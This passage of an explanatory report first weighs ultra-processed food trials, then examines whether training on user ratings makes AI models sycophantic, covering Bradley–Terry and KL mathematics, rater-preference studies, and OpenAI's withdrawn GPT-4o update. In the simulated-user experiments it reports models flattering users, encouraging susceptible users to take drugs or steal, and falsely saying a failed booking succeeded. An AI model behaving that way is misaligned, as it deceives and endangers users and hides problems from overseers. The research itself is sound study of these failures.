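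The diets differed in other ways that could explain the result. Excluding drinks, the ultra-processed meals had about 85% more calories per gram, and people ate them faster. The ultra-processed diet also had slightly less protein, so people might have eaten more to get enough. The researchers calculated that the protein gap could account for at most about half of the difference in calorie intake. *Interpreting ultraprocessed food trial evidence* (2026) adds that the menus contained very different dishes, such as ravioli on one and baked cod on the other.

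A Japanese trial found an even larger difference, of 813 calories a day. The nutrition scholar Marion Nestle (2024) reported that its investigators attributed this to less chewing. But the trial involved only nine men, who knew which diet they were on and spent just a week on each.

Hall designed a second trial to separate two of the possible causes, calorie density and hyper-palatable combinations. It compared a minimally processed diet with three ultra-processed ones. The meal compositions in this table come from Hall (2024), a set of slides. The results come from his 2025 interview with Bonnie Liebman of *Nutrition Action*, after an analysis of the first half of the participants.

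| Diet | Calories from ultra-processed food | Calories from hyper-palatable food | Calories per gram, without drinks | Early result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally processed | 0% | 53% | 0.99 | The baseline |
| Ultra-processed, dense, more hyper-palatable food | 88% | 74% | 1.95 | About 1,000 more calories a day |
| Ultra-processed, dense, less hyper-palatable food | 80% | 56% | 1.90 | Overeating, perhaps not as much |
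| Ultra-processed, less dense, less hyper-palatable food | 81% | 55% | 1.01 | No overeating |

The last two diets were almost equally hyper-palatable, yet people overate only on the denser one, which is good evidence that calorie density matters. The evidence on nutrient combinations is weaker. Cutting hyper-palatable food from 74% of calories to 56% may have reduced overeating somewhat, but Hall was tentative about this. The trial also had no diet that was low in density and high in hyper-palatable food, so it can't show what the combinations do on their own. The baseline meals also got more than half of their calories from hyper-palatable food.

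Hall has since finished the trial. In IFT's *Probing the Gray Areas of UPF Research*, he said the dense, more hyper-palatable diet still caused overeating, and reducing both properties prevented it even when about 80% of the calories came from ultra-processed food. He told Liebman that additives such as dyes and emulsifiers therefore don't seem very important for overeating, although he had not tested them directly.

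In *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines on weight and cardiometabolic health* (2025), researchers gave 55 overweight or obese adults in England eight weeks of food on each of two diets that followed official nutrition advice. People lost about 2% of their weight on the minimally processed diet and 1% on the ultra-processed one. Ultra-processed food therefore doesn't always cause weight gain. Hall, a co-author, told Liebman that the minimally processed diet was also less calorie-dense.

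*Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets* (2025) compared two diets that were both about 95% ultra-processed. One used foods that people eat quickly and the other used foods that take longer to eat. People ate more on the diet of quickly eaten foods throughout the full two weeks. Since both diets were about equally ultra-processed, the amount of processing can't explain the difference.

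Some studies found no extra eating. *The Influence of Ultraprocessed Food Consumption on Energy Intake in Emerging Adulthood* (2025) gave 27 people aged 18 to 25 diets with the same calorie density, one of them 81% ultra-processed. After two weeks, they ate about the same amount at a buffet whichever diet they had been on. An exploratory analysis found an increase among those aged 18 to 21, but it involved only part of a small group. The researchers also fixed the amount of food during the two weeks, so they tested whether a diet changes later appetite rather than whether people overeat while on it.

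*A Critical Review of the Science on "Highly" Processed Food Intake and Body Weight* (2026) discusses a trial by Preston and colleagues in which 43 men living at home ate about the same number of calories on both diets. This is weak evidence against Hall's results because the trial assigned each man either an adequate or an excessive supply of calories and had no objective check on what he ate. *Ultra-processed foods and cardiometabolic risk* (2026) reports that all of these trials were small and short, with roughly 10 to 55 people and durations of two days to eight weeks, so no trial has shown what such diets do over several years.

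### Whether taste is to blame

Ludwig argues that the idea of hyper-palatable food is circular, because scientists define these foods by nutrient combinations linked to overeating and then explain the overeating by saying that the foods are too palatable. He quotes a 2020 review by de Araujo and colleagues, which concluded that "palatability affects what one eats but does not reflect how much one eats". He also notes that people often binge on rather bland foods, such as bread and popcorn, and asks why a home-cooked dish with the same nutrients wouldn't have the same effect if the nutrients are responsible.

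His criticism of the name is fair. Nobody measured pleasure when setting the thresholds, and Hall, too, told IFT that "hyperpalatable" might be a misnomer, because people in his 2019 trial did not find the meals more pleasant. But the thresholds themselves are not circular, because a researcher can calculate whether a food meets them without knowing how much of it people eat, and then test whether people eat more of it, as Hall's second trial partly did. Someone who believes in the thresholds can also accept that home-cooked food may have the same effect, since the thresholds apply to all solid food.

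Jun and colleagues offer another reply, which distinguishes liking a food, the pleasure of eating it, from wanting it, the drive to get more. They argue that combinations of fat, sugar and salt mainly increase wanting, and that wanting predicts overeating better than liking does. A person can keep eating chips after most of the enjoyment has faded, as the party guest did. This would explain why Hall's participants ate more of food that they didn't rate more highly. But it also weakens the case against the bliss point, because Moskowitz asked his tasters how much they liked a sample. If overeating comes from wanting, the recipe they liked best may not be the one people overeat.

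Ludwig prefers an explanation based on how quickly the body digests carbohydrates. Refined starch and sugar raise blood sugar quickly, and people get hungry again when it falls. He describes an experiment with two equally sweet meals that had the same calories and nutrients. Four hours after the meal with fast-digesting carbohydrates, people had lower blood sugar, felt hungrier, and had more activity in a part of the brain involved in craving. However, glucose monitors in Hall's 2019 trial showed no significant difference between the diets in average blood sugar or in how much it varied, although people ate far more on one of them. Fast-digesting carbohydrates may well increase hunger, but they don't obviously explain why people in Hall's trial ate more on that diet.

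Calorie density has more direct support, because people overate in Hall's second trial when density was high and not when it was low. Hall told IFT that ultra-processed foods tend to be dense because manufacturers remove water to make them last longer. If so, some of the overeating results from efforts to extend shelf life, not to make food delicious. Ludwig doubts that density explains overeating, because many low-fat products of the 1980s and 1990s had fewer calories per gram and did not make people thinner. His argument covers decades, which is much longer than the weeks Hall's trials lasted, but a great deal else changed in that time, while the trials controlled what people were offered.

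Eating speed probably matters too, given the trial of fast and slow foods. It can't be the whole explanation, because people in Hall's second trial ate at about the same speed on all the diets, even though their intake differed by hundreds of calories a day. Something about unprocessed food may also help people eat less. In *Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake*, Brunstrom, Schatzker and colleagues (2025), with Hall as a co-author, reanalyzed the 2019 data and attributed part of the difference to "nutritional intelligence" in how people choose among unprocessed foods.

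Some researchers think that averages from small trials miss the people who are most at risk. Gearhardt, Brownell and Brandt (2026), in *Beyond False Dichotomies in Ultra‐Processed Food Policy*, argue that companies engineer these foods for reward and excessive consumption, and that the right comparison is with addictive products such as cigarettes. They point to people who report intense cravings and repeated failures to cut down. Those reports deserve to be taken seriously, and a trial of 20 volunteers without eating disorders could easily miss them. But they don't show which property of the food causes the cravings, or whether it is the one that taste tests measure. (Gearhardt has done consulting work, some of it paid, for law firms on ultra-processed food.)

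Even if Ludwig is right that taste affects only what people eat, and not how much, it could still lead to overeating. *Ultraprocessed Foods and Obesity Risk* (2023), a review that disputes much of the case for hyper-palatability, accepts that sensory appeal is the main influence on which foods people choose. Suppose a shopper chooses a frozen pizza for its taste instead of a soup with half as many calories per gram. She may eat the same weight of food and still take in twice the calories. Hall's trials could not detect this effect because the researchers chose the menus. People in the 2019 trial could decide how much to eat, but they could not swap one diet for the other or consider the price.

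Firms systematically optimized liking, and people overeat some of the diets made from their products, but this doesn't establish that the optimized taste causes the overeating. Calorie density, texture and the speed of digestion may cause much of it, while taste may mainly determine which products people buy. The equivalent for assistants would be a warm manner that brings users back to a product whose bad advice harms them. A company could then correct the advice and keep the warmth, just as Hall's team stopped the overeating while still serving ultra-processed food.

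## Do user ratings teach a model to flatter?

Mathematics and simulations show that training an assistant on people's ratings can turn a slight preference for agreement among raters into a strong tendency to agree in the model. This is the usual argument against such training. But when researchers compared open models before and after preference training, they found that most of the flattery was present before the training.

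### How training magnifies a preference for agreement

Suppose a user asks a model whether muscle turns into fat when people stop exercising, and adds that she mistakenly thinks it does. Suppose also that before preference training, the model agrees with her in 30% of its answers and corrects her in the rest. Shapira and colleagues worked out how preference training changes that 30%.

The first step is to train the reward model, usually with the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the scores of two answers into the chance that a rater picks one over the other. If answer A has score *r*<sub>A</sub> and answer B has score *r*<sub>B</sub>:

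Chance that A wins = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being picked. A lead of one unit gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a lead of two gives it 88%. The developer fits the scores to the raters' choices as closely as possible. So if raters pick the agreeing answer over the correction 73% of the time, the agreeing answer gets one more unit of reward.

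The developer then trains the assistant to earn as much reward as possible without moving too far from the starting model:

Maximize: average reward − (1/β) × distance from the starting model

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The number β (beta) sets how hard the training pushes. When β is large, distance costs little and the model can change a great deal. This problem has an exact solution, in which each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by a weight:

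New probability ∝ starting probability × e^(β*r*)

Suppose corrections in the muscle example earn 0, agreeing answers earn 1, and β = 1. Corrections then have a weight of e^0 = 1 and agreeing answers e^1 ≈ 2.72. Out of 100 starting answers, the 30 that agree now count as 81.5 and the 70 corrections still count as 70, so agreement's share rises from 30% to 81.5/151.5, or about 54%. The table shows the results of harder training, and of training a model that almost never agreed at the start.

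| β | Agreement, starting from 30% | Agreement, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 30% | 1% |
| 1 | 54% | 3% |
| 2 | 76% | 7% |
| 3 | 90% | 17% |

Shapira and colleagues prove a general version of this result:

Change in agreement = Cov(agreement, e^(β*r*)) / average of e^(β*r*)

The covariance and the average weight are both calculated over the starting model's answers. The average weight is always positive, so flattery rises exactly when the covariance is positive, meaning that agreeing answers tend to have larger weights than the rest. In the example, the covariance is 0.3 × 0.7 × (2.72 − 1) ≈ 0.36 and the average weight is about 1.52. Dividing the covariance by the average weight gives a rise of 24 percentage points, from 30% to 54%. The product 0.3 × 0.7 would be close to zero if the model almost always or almost never agreed, so training would change its rate of agreement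 very little.

When β is small, training favors the kind of answer with the higher average reward. Harder training, with a larger β, can reverse this. Suppose that agreeing answers still earn 1, but one correction in ten is clear and helpful enough to earn 4, while the other nine earn 0. Corrections then earn 0.4 on average, so gentle training (β = 0.2) raises agreement from 30% to 32%. With β = 1, the excellent corrections have a weight of about 55 each, and agreement falls from 30% to 15%.

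The same complication affects the raters' choices. Suppose that nine in ten agreeing answers beat a typical correction 60% of the time, and the rest win only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of all comparisons, but its average reward is slightly lower than that of corrections, because the formula gives very low scores to answers that lose so often. Counting how often raters choose agreement is therefore not enough to determine whether the reward favors it.

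Raters may choose agreement because it seems kinder to the user, even when they know the user is wrong. They may also share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that shared mistakes are a worse problem when the person who asked the question also rates the answer. That would make users' thumbs-up clicks a riskier signal than paid raters' choices.

The researchers tested how often real reward models score agreement above correction, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes a right one. For each question, a model wrote 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections, and public reward models scored them all. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then had another model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. When there were more answers to choose from, the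 selected answer agreed with the user more often on the questions where agreement had scored higher, and less often on the others. However, the agreeing answers in the first test came from a model instructed to support the user, so their scores may reflect an encouraging tone as well as agreement itself.

Shapira and colleagues also derive a correction, which subtracts a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. If *m*<sub>1</sub> is the average weight of agreeing answers and *m*<sub>0</sub> is the average weight of corrections, the penalty is:

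λ = (1/β) × ln(*m*<sub>1</sub>/*m*<sub>0</sub>), or zero if this is negative

In the muscle example λ is 1, which cancels the extra reward and keeps agreement at 30%. They prove that this penalty makes the smallest change to the trained model, measured by KL divergence, that stops flattery from rising. They did not test the penalty, but they cite work by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar one reduced flattery. To use it, a developer would need a detector that can recognize agreement, even as selective framing, and would need to know which of the users' beliefs are false. The penalty also doesn't lower agreement below the original 30%.

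### What raters prefer

Much of the case against ratings goes back to *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). The researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers had picked the more helpful answer in each pair. They used GPT-4 to compare the answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. A statistical model fitted to these features predicted the crowdworkers' choices with about 71% accuracy on pairs not used to fit it.

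Whether an answer matched the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of whether it was chosen, though not always the best. Its effect was modest, since no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Truthful answers were also more likely to be chosen, other things being equal.

Sharma and colleagues also wrote answers to 266 common misconceptions. The reward model that Anthropic had used for Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the agreeing answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing answer higher almost half the time. Human raters mostly chose the explained correction, but became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. The raters couldn't look anything up,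 and they weren't the people who held the belief.

The effects of training were mixed even in this study. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model gave increasingly biased feedback on work that users said they liked, and repeated more of users' mistakes. When the researchers instead used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an older model, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured decreased. Claude 2 was already sycophantic at the start of its reinforcement learning, so Sharma and colleagues concluded that earlier training had probably contributed.

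Three years later, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) analyzed the same Anthropic dataset and two others in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They had a language model grade how much each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The gaps in the table are the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable.

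| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or personal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers judging helpfulness | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of an open voting site | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In Anthropic's data, people mostly rewarded agreement when the user was right, which isn't sycophancy. Chatbot Arena voters, by contrast, favored agreement most strongly when a user made an invalid claim about morality or another person, such as who was to blame in a quarrel. These voters judge answers to their own questions, so this fits the conjecture about people who rate their own conversations. But the datasets also differ in their questions, the models that answered them and the instructions to raters, any of which could explain the difference.

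A weak preference can still matter if training optimizes strongly for it. If raters chose agreement 55% of the time, agreement would earn an extra 0.2 units of reward. In the muscle example, this would raise agreement from 30% to only 34% with β = 1, but to 54%, as before, with β = 5. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined the data without training a model on it, so we can't infer from the small gaps they found how much flattery such training would produce.

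Replacing human raters with an AI judge doesn't necessarily solve the problem. The Meta team picked 20 admirable values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favor flattery. They asked Claude to write a grading guide for each value, and some of the guides rewarded agreement even though the team hadn't asked for that. In the guide for social harmony, Claude wrote that the judge should reward answers that avoid contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". After 1,000 training steps, a small Llama model agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time under guides that emphasized the values, and 36.9% under guides that played them down. With 20 values picked at random, emphasizing the values raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others.

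### Training on simulated users

The studies so far concern raters who compare answers. Users who click a thumbs-up inside a conversation also reveal something about themselves, and a model could learn to treat some of them differently. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct on feedback from users simulated by another language model, which also rated the answers. In each round, they trained the assistant on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings, then collected new ones.

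The assistant had been through safety training and at the start behaved well in almost all of the scenarios. Within a few rounds, it was encouraging simulated users who wanted to take drugs or steal, because those users rewarded support. When a booking tool failed, the assistant told users their ticket was booked, because they couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about one.

At first, every simulated user rewarded bad behavior, which is unrealistic, so the researchers reduced the share of such users to 2% in the therapy scenario. The assistant learned to identify them from details of their background and encouraged only them, while it gave everyone else sensible advice. It did so even when the background didn't describe these users as gullible. Paid raters are harder to exploit this way because a model usually has no information about the rater who will judge its answer.

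Two safeguards worked poorly. Mixing in ordinary safety training made little difference in the therapy scenario, even when it supplied up to three quarters of the data. Using a second model to filter out harmful conversations stopped the assistant from lying about bookings, but the assistant then began talking users out of booking at all. Standard sycophancy tests often showed no change after the harmful training. Scores stayed the same when only 2% of users were susceptible, so a company relying on these tests could have released the model without noticing the problem.

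These experiments show what training does if some users reward harmful answers, but not how many real users would, because a language model simulated all of the users. Williams and colleagues argue that a small minority is enough to produce these effects, and that such a minority plausibly exists.

A later study, *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026), found that the result depends on the model and the scenario. It adapted three of the scenarios for 11 models of different sizes and used a different training method. Half of the simulated users were susceptible. In one example, an aspiring fashion model asks whether she should start smoking to stay thin, and the trained assistant tells her "you'd be a fool not to try". A tired new parent who asks about smoking gets advice on managing stress.

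Larger models exploited susceptible users less in the therapy scenario but more in the other two. Eshuijs and colleagues traced this difference to features of the scenarios, such as whether the instructions gave the assistant the role of a therapist. In the therapy scenario, a model could also get high ratings safely, for example by using a kinder tone, and the larger models tended to do so.

The training method also matters. Williams and colleagues kept the 10 best and 10 worst of 160 conversations in each round, so one rare manipulative answer with a high rating could influence the model. The later study compared five answers to the same message, which mostly strengthens what the model already says fairly often. As in the covariance formula, such training has little effect on answers that the starting model almost never gives.

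### Models before and after preference training

If ratings are the main cause of flattery, flattery should rise sharply during preference training. Outsiders can't check this for ChatGPT or Claude, because the companies don't release intermediate versions of the models. Yang and colleagues could check it for three open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, and used three benchmarks that measure quite different things.

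- SycEval asks questions about mathematics and medicine, then disputes the answers. The objections start with plain disagreement and go on to claims of authority, arguments and citations. The score is the rate at which a model abandons a correct answer for a wrong one.
- The Perez benchmark, named after the researcher Ethan Perez, presents a user who describes their background and states an opinion on politics, philosophy or language research. The model then chooses between two positions. A score of 50% means that it agrees no more often than it disagrees.
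- ELEPHANT asks for personal advice, including on Reddit posts whose authors other users had judged to be in the wrong. It counts answers that validate the user's feelings, avoid direct guidance or accept a doubtful premise.

The table gives the scores in percent, with higher numbers meaning more sycophancy.

| Benchmark | Model | After pre-training | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training |
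|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 |
| Perez | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 |
| Perez | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 |
| Perez | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 |

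In every row, the fine-tuned model already scored at least 92% of what it scored after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. OLMo 3 became more sycophantic on all three benchmarks and SmolLM3 on none, so the effect seems to depend on each developer's data and methods. The largest late increase came after preference training, when OLMo 3's Perez score rose another 11.7 points in a final stage that rewards answers a program can check.

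SmolLM3 already agreed with 92% of the opinions before preference training, which left little room for an increase. The large increase on ELEPHANT during fine-tuning may partly reflect politeness, as with the considerate rewrites of Reddit comments, because the benchmark counts validation and indirect phrasing as sycophancy.

Yang and colleagues also looked for flattery in the training data. They compared a model's internal activity when it chose an agreeing answer and when it chose a disagreeing one, and took the average difference as a "sycophancy direction". Pushing the activity further in this direction made SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 much more flattering in open-ended conversation but hardly affected OLMo 3. They then measured how strongly each training dataset activated this direction.

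On average, examples from fine-tuning and preference training activated the direction to a similar degree. But the models saw between 7 and 43 times as many fine-tuning examples, and the four highest-scoring datasets for each model all came from fine-tuning. Preference training still pushed the models towards the direction, because the preferred answers activated it more than the rejected ones in all three model families. The number of examples is only a rough guide to influence, and the highest-scoring data contained many words like "glad" and "pleased", which may indicate cheerfulness more than flattery.

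*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, October 2026) helps explain why researchers keep reaching different conclusions about where flattery begins. The study tested 13 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions and separately measured, in log-odds, two quantities that a simple count of changed answers mixes together. The lead is how strongly the model favors its own answer over the one the user suggests, and the push is how much the suggestion reduces that lead.

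A model switches to the suggested answer only if the suggestion's push is at least as large as the model's lead. A suggestion with a push of 2 changes the answer of a model with a lead of 1 but not that of a model with a lead of 4, even though it influences both equally. Post-training (all training after pre-training) made the models' leads about 2 to 20 times larger. A post-trained assistant can therefore change its answers less often than its pre-trained version even if the user's opinion influences it just as much.

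Yao and colleagues found two kinds of sycophancy with different origins. Pre-trained models already deferred to someone's claim about the answer when the question included it, and they gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger known to be unreliable. Post-training mostly preserved this ranking. Merely mentioning an option also made models more likely to choose it, so part of the effect isn't deference.

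The second kind appeared when a user objected to the model's answer. Pre-trained models mostly kept their correct answers when told "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". The finished assistants gave up more than half of their low-confidence answers and between 6% and 52% of their most confident ones. Models that had only been fine-tuned already did this. Preference training then reduced this tendency in Tülu 3, while in OLMo 2 it grew at every stage.

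This seems to conflict with the high SycEval scores of the pre-trained models in Yang's study, but SycEval's objections include arguments and citations, while the objection here gave no reason. Other studies from 2026 still disagree. According to Yao and colleagues, Genadi and colleagues found that small pre-trained models give in to an objection that gives no reason about half the time, while Blank and colleagues found that the tendency to give in grows mainly during preference training.

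### Whether the findings conflict

The mathematics and the open-model studies are compatible. Shapira and colleagues prove that training increases flattery if the reward favors it, and in their tests the reward favored flattery on only 30–40% of questions. Preference training could therefore increase flattery on those questions and reduce it on the rest, leaving the average almost unchanged. There could still be a serious problem if the increases fall on the questions where bad advice does the most damage.

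Ratings may also have influenced the open models before their own preference training began. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that frontier models generated much of the fine-tuning data, and those models had already been through preference training, so they may have passed on flattery learned from ratings. To check for this, the researchers measured a public dataset of human preferences and found that it activated the sycophancy direction less than the models' own training data did. That is weak evidence, because it doesn't show what the frontier models learned from their private ratings. A better test would be to fine-tune one copy of a model on answers written by people and another copy on answers from a commercial assistant.

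Training on user ratings can't explain all of the flattery, since models that had only been pre-trained already deferred to users' claims. Some of it also begins after training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a short profile of the user just before a question, as an assistant with a memory feature might. Inappropriate agreement rose in every model, by an average of 7 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The profiles were invented and the questions were designed to invite flattery, so the increase in ordinary use could be smaller. But a company could make its assistant more flattering by adding a memory feature, without training on any new ratings.

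The open models also can't show what happens when a company trains on its own users' reactions. Their makers used fixed, published sets of preferred and rejected answers, and in Tülu 3's case a language model judged which answers were better. OpenAI, by contrast, used thumbs-up clicks from its users in 2025. The small changes that Yang and colleagues measured are therefore weak evidence about the effect of live product feedback.

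Meta has come closer to testing this in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which used the heart reactions that people can leave on Meta AI's replies. People left hearts on only about one reply in a thousand, often in emotional conversations or to say goodbye. The team chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. They trained a reward model to predict hearts, then made three versions of a Llama model that differed only in how much weight training gave to this prediction.

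In an A/B test with users, the version with a small weight on hearts received 9.7% more of them than the version with none, and the version with a larger weight received 28% more. The replies became more "positive and bubbly", while scores for helpfulness and safety fell in the company's own tests. Training too hard for hearts also made replies keep ending with "Bye! Sending Love!".

A gushing goodbye is annoying, but it isn't sycophancy. The heart counts and the helpfulness and safety scores don't measure whether the most popular version agreed more often with users who were wrong. Running SycEval or ELEPHANT on the three versions would isolate the effect of live ratings much better than any of the open-model studies, because the versions differed only in the weight given to users' reactions.

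## Did engagement metrics shape ChatGPT's personality?

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew connects engagement to flattery more directly than Meta's hearts do. In April 2025 the company tested several versions of ChatGPT with ordinary users. They came back more often to one that OpenAI's tone specialists considered too flattering, and the company released that version to everyone.

OpenAI has published its own account of the episode. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reconstructed it for the New York Times from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Some spoke with the company's approval, and others anonymously because they feared losing their jobs.

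### How OpenAI came to release it

When ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, people at OpenAI cared mainly about whether their demonstrations impressed other researchers. Nick Turley, who had come from consumer companies such as Instacart, wanted to know how often people used the product. In early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience measurement company to track hourly, daily, weekly and monthly use. Turley told the Times that this was controversial because some colleagues didn't see why usage mattered. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure.

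That month, engineers were preparing an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. They made many candidate versions with slightly different training recipes, picked the handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety, and gave those to some users in an A/B test. One, which staff called HH, stood out. Four employees said users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

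HH then went to Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, for what the company calls a "vibe check". A member of the team said HH felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. OpenAI released it anyway, finishing the rollout on Friday, April 25.

Users began complaining right away. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". OpenAI later acknowledged more serious effects, including fueling anger and urging impulsive actions. Late on Sunday, the company tried to reduce the flattery by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

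The previous version, GG, came out in late March and also flattered people. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had been too sycophantic. But GG was also better at math, science and coding than its predecessor, and OpenAI didn't want to lose those gains. So the rollback to GG removed only the worst of the flattery, and hundreds of millions of people kept using a model that Altman had criticized as too sycophantic.

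### Where the accounts differ

| | What OpenAI published | What the Times reported, largely from employees |
|---|---|---|
| The A/B test | The users who tried the update seemed to like it | Users preferred HH and were more likely to return daily |
| The warning | Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy | The tone team objected to the validation and set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy |
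| The decision | OpenAI launched because of the positive signals from users | Performance metrics won out over the tone team's judgment |
| The cause | Several changes, including a new thumbs-up reward, together weakened the main reward signal | Training gave too much weight to conversations that users liked |

The disagreement about the warning matters most. In OpenAI's version, a few testers felt vaguely uneasy about the tone, and ignoring them looks like an understandable misjudgment. If the tone team was already discussing sycophancy by name, the company knew what the problem was, though perhaps not how bad it would get. OpenAI does accept that choosing the test results over its testers' doubts was "the wrong call".

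OpenAI's explanation of the cause also developed over several days. The company first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* collected remarks by two employees. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer, blamed a system message with unintended effects, while Joanne Jang, the head of Model Behavior, said the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used people's feedback. These explanations are compatible. The Sunday change to the system prompt removed much of the flattery, which shows that the prompt affects how much ChatGPT flatters, but the new prompt could also have hidden a problem caused by training.

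OpenAI's fuller account, published on May 2, depends on how a developer combines several rewards. Suppose that the main reward gives a frank answer 1 point and a flattering one 0.6, while a reward based on thumbs-up clicks gives the frank answer 0.5 and the flattering one 1. If the clicks count for 20% of the total, the frank answer wins by 0.90 to 0.68. If they count for 50%, the flattering answer wins by 0.80 to 0.75. The main reward still favors the frank answer by the same margin, but it counts for less of the total. With these invented numbers, the flattering answer wins once clicks count for more than about 44%. A team that tests each new reward separately, at a low weight, could miss this effect.

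User feedback had influenced GPT-4o well before April. According to *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), a Wall Street Journal report, training on such feedback significantly raised the number of daily users. One person who had worked on the model called the increase a "'wow' bump". According to further passages of the report, quoted on ziyunli's personal website, ChatGPT showed people two answers and asked which they preferred, millions of times a day, and engineers trained GPT-4o on a distillation of the votes. They called this "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. Early versions trained heavily this way did little better on internal tests of science and reasoning. Engineers kept using the votes in later updates, although some staff warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

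This is the best public evidence that training on preference signals brought people back to ChatGPT. But people also vote for answers that are clearer, better laid out or friendlier, and a science test wouldn't measure those qualities. The effects of HH are also hard to separate, because it combined the thumbs-up reward with changes to memory and fresher data. An assistant that remembers a user's unfinished novel gives her a reason to return even if it never praises her writing. OpenAI could separate these effects by testing HH with and without the thumbs-up reward, but its posts about the update include no such comparison and no return rates.

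It's also unclear how long HH's advantage would have lasted. One warm answer is pleasant, but being called a genius over and over may become irritating, much as a snack that people prefer after two mouthfuls can become cloying as they eat more. OpenAI withdrew the update too quickly for anyone to find out whether people would have gradually stopped using it.

### GPT-5 and the loss of GPT-4o

GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, was less flattering. *Egy korszak véget ér*, an article on the Hungarian technology site PCWPlus, reports OpenAI's own figures. On sycophancy tests, the share of flattering answers fell from 14.5% with GPT-4o to under 6% with GPT-5. In early measurements of real use, excessive agreement fell by 69% among free users and 75% among subscribers.

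Turley told Heath that OpenAI had removed GPT-4o at the same time so that people wouldn't have to choose a model, and that he was surprised by how strongly people felt about one model's personality. Usage was growing well, so Heath asked why OpenAI would pay to keep the old model running. Turley answered that a good product has to serve its most committed users as well as the average one, and that usage data "might not actually show their sentiment adequately".

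In both April and August, usage looked healthy while a vocal group complained, first about too much flattery and then about too little warmth. OpenAI gave way both times. A company that considered only usage would have kept HH and left GPT-4o retired. But the August reversal also made commercial sense, since OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users.

By October, Turley was more worried about usage. Four employees told the Times that he declared a "Code Orange", writing that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a list of goals that included raising the number of daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI could have pursued that with a faster app or better answers, and Turley didn't ask for flattery in the memo as reported. Still, if users weren't connecting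 with a less validating model, making it more validating again would be an obvious way to try to increase daily use.

Other employees told The Information, a technology news site, about similar pressure, according to a summary in The Decoder, *ChatGPT's memory could turn personal details into ads*. About one in five OpenAI employees had previously worked at Meta, and an internal task force asked staff whether the company was becoming too much like it. There were signs that engagement metrics were taking precedence in post-training, to get people to log in daily. The summary's example is that ChatGPT tends to end an answer with several suggestions for what to ask next. These suggestions may prolong a conversation without flattering the user, so they are better evidence of the company's goals than of sycophancy.

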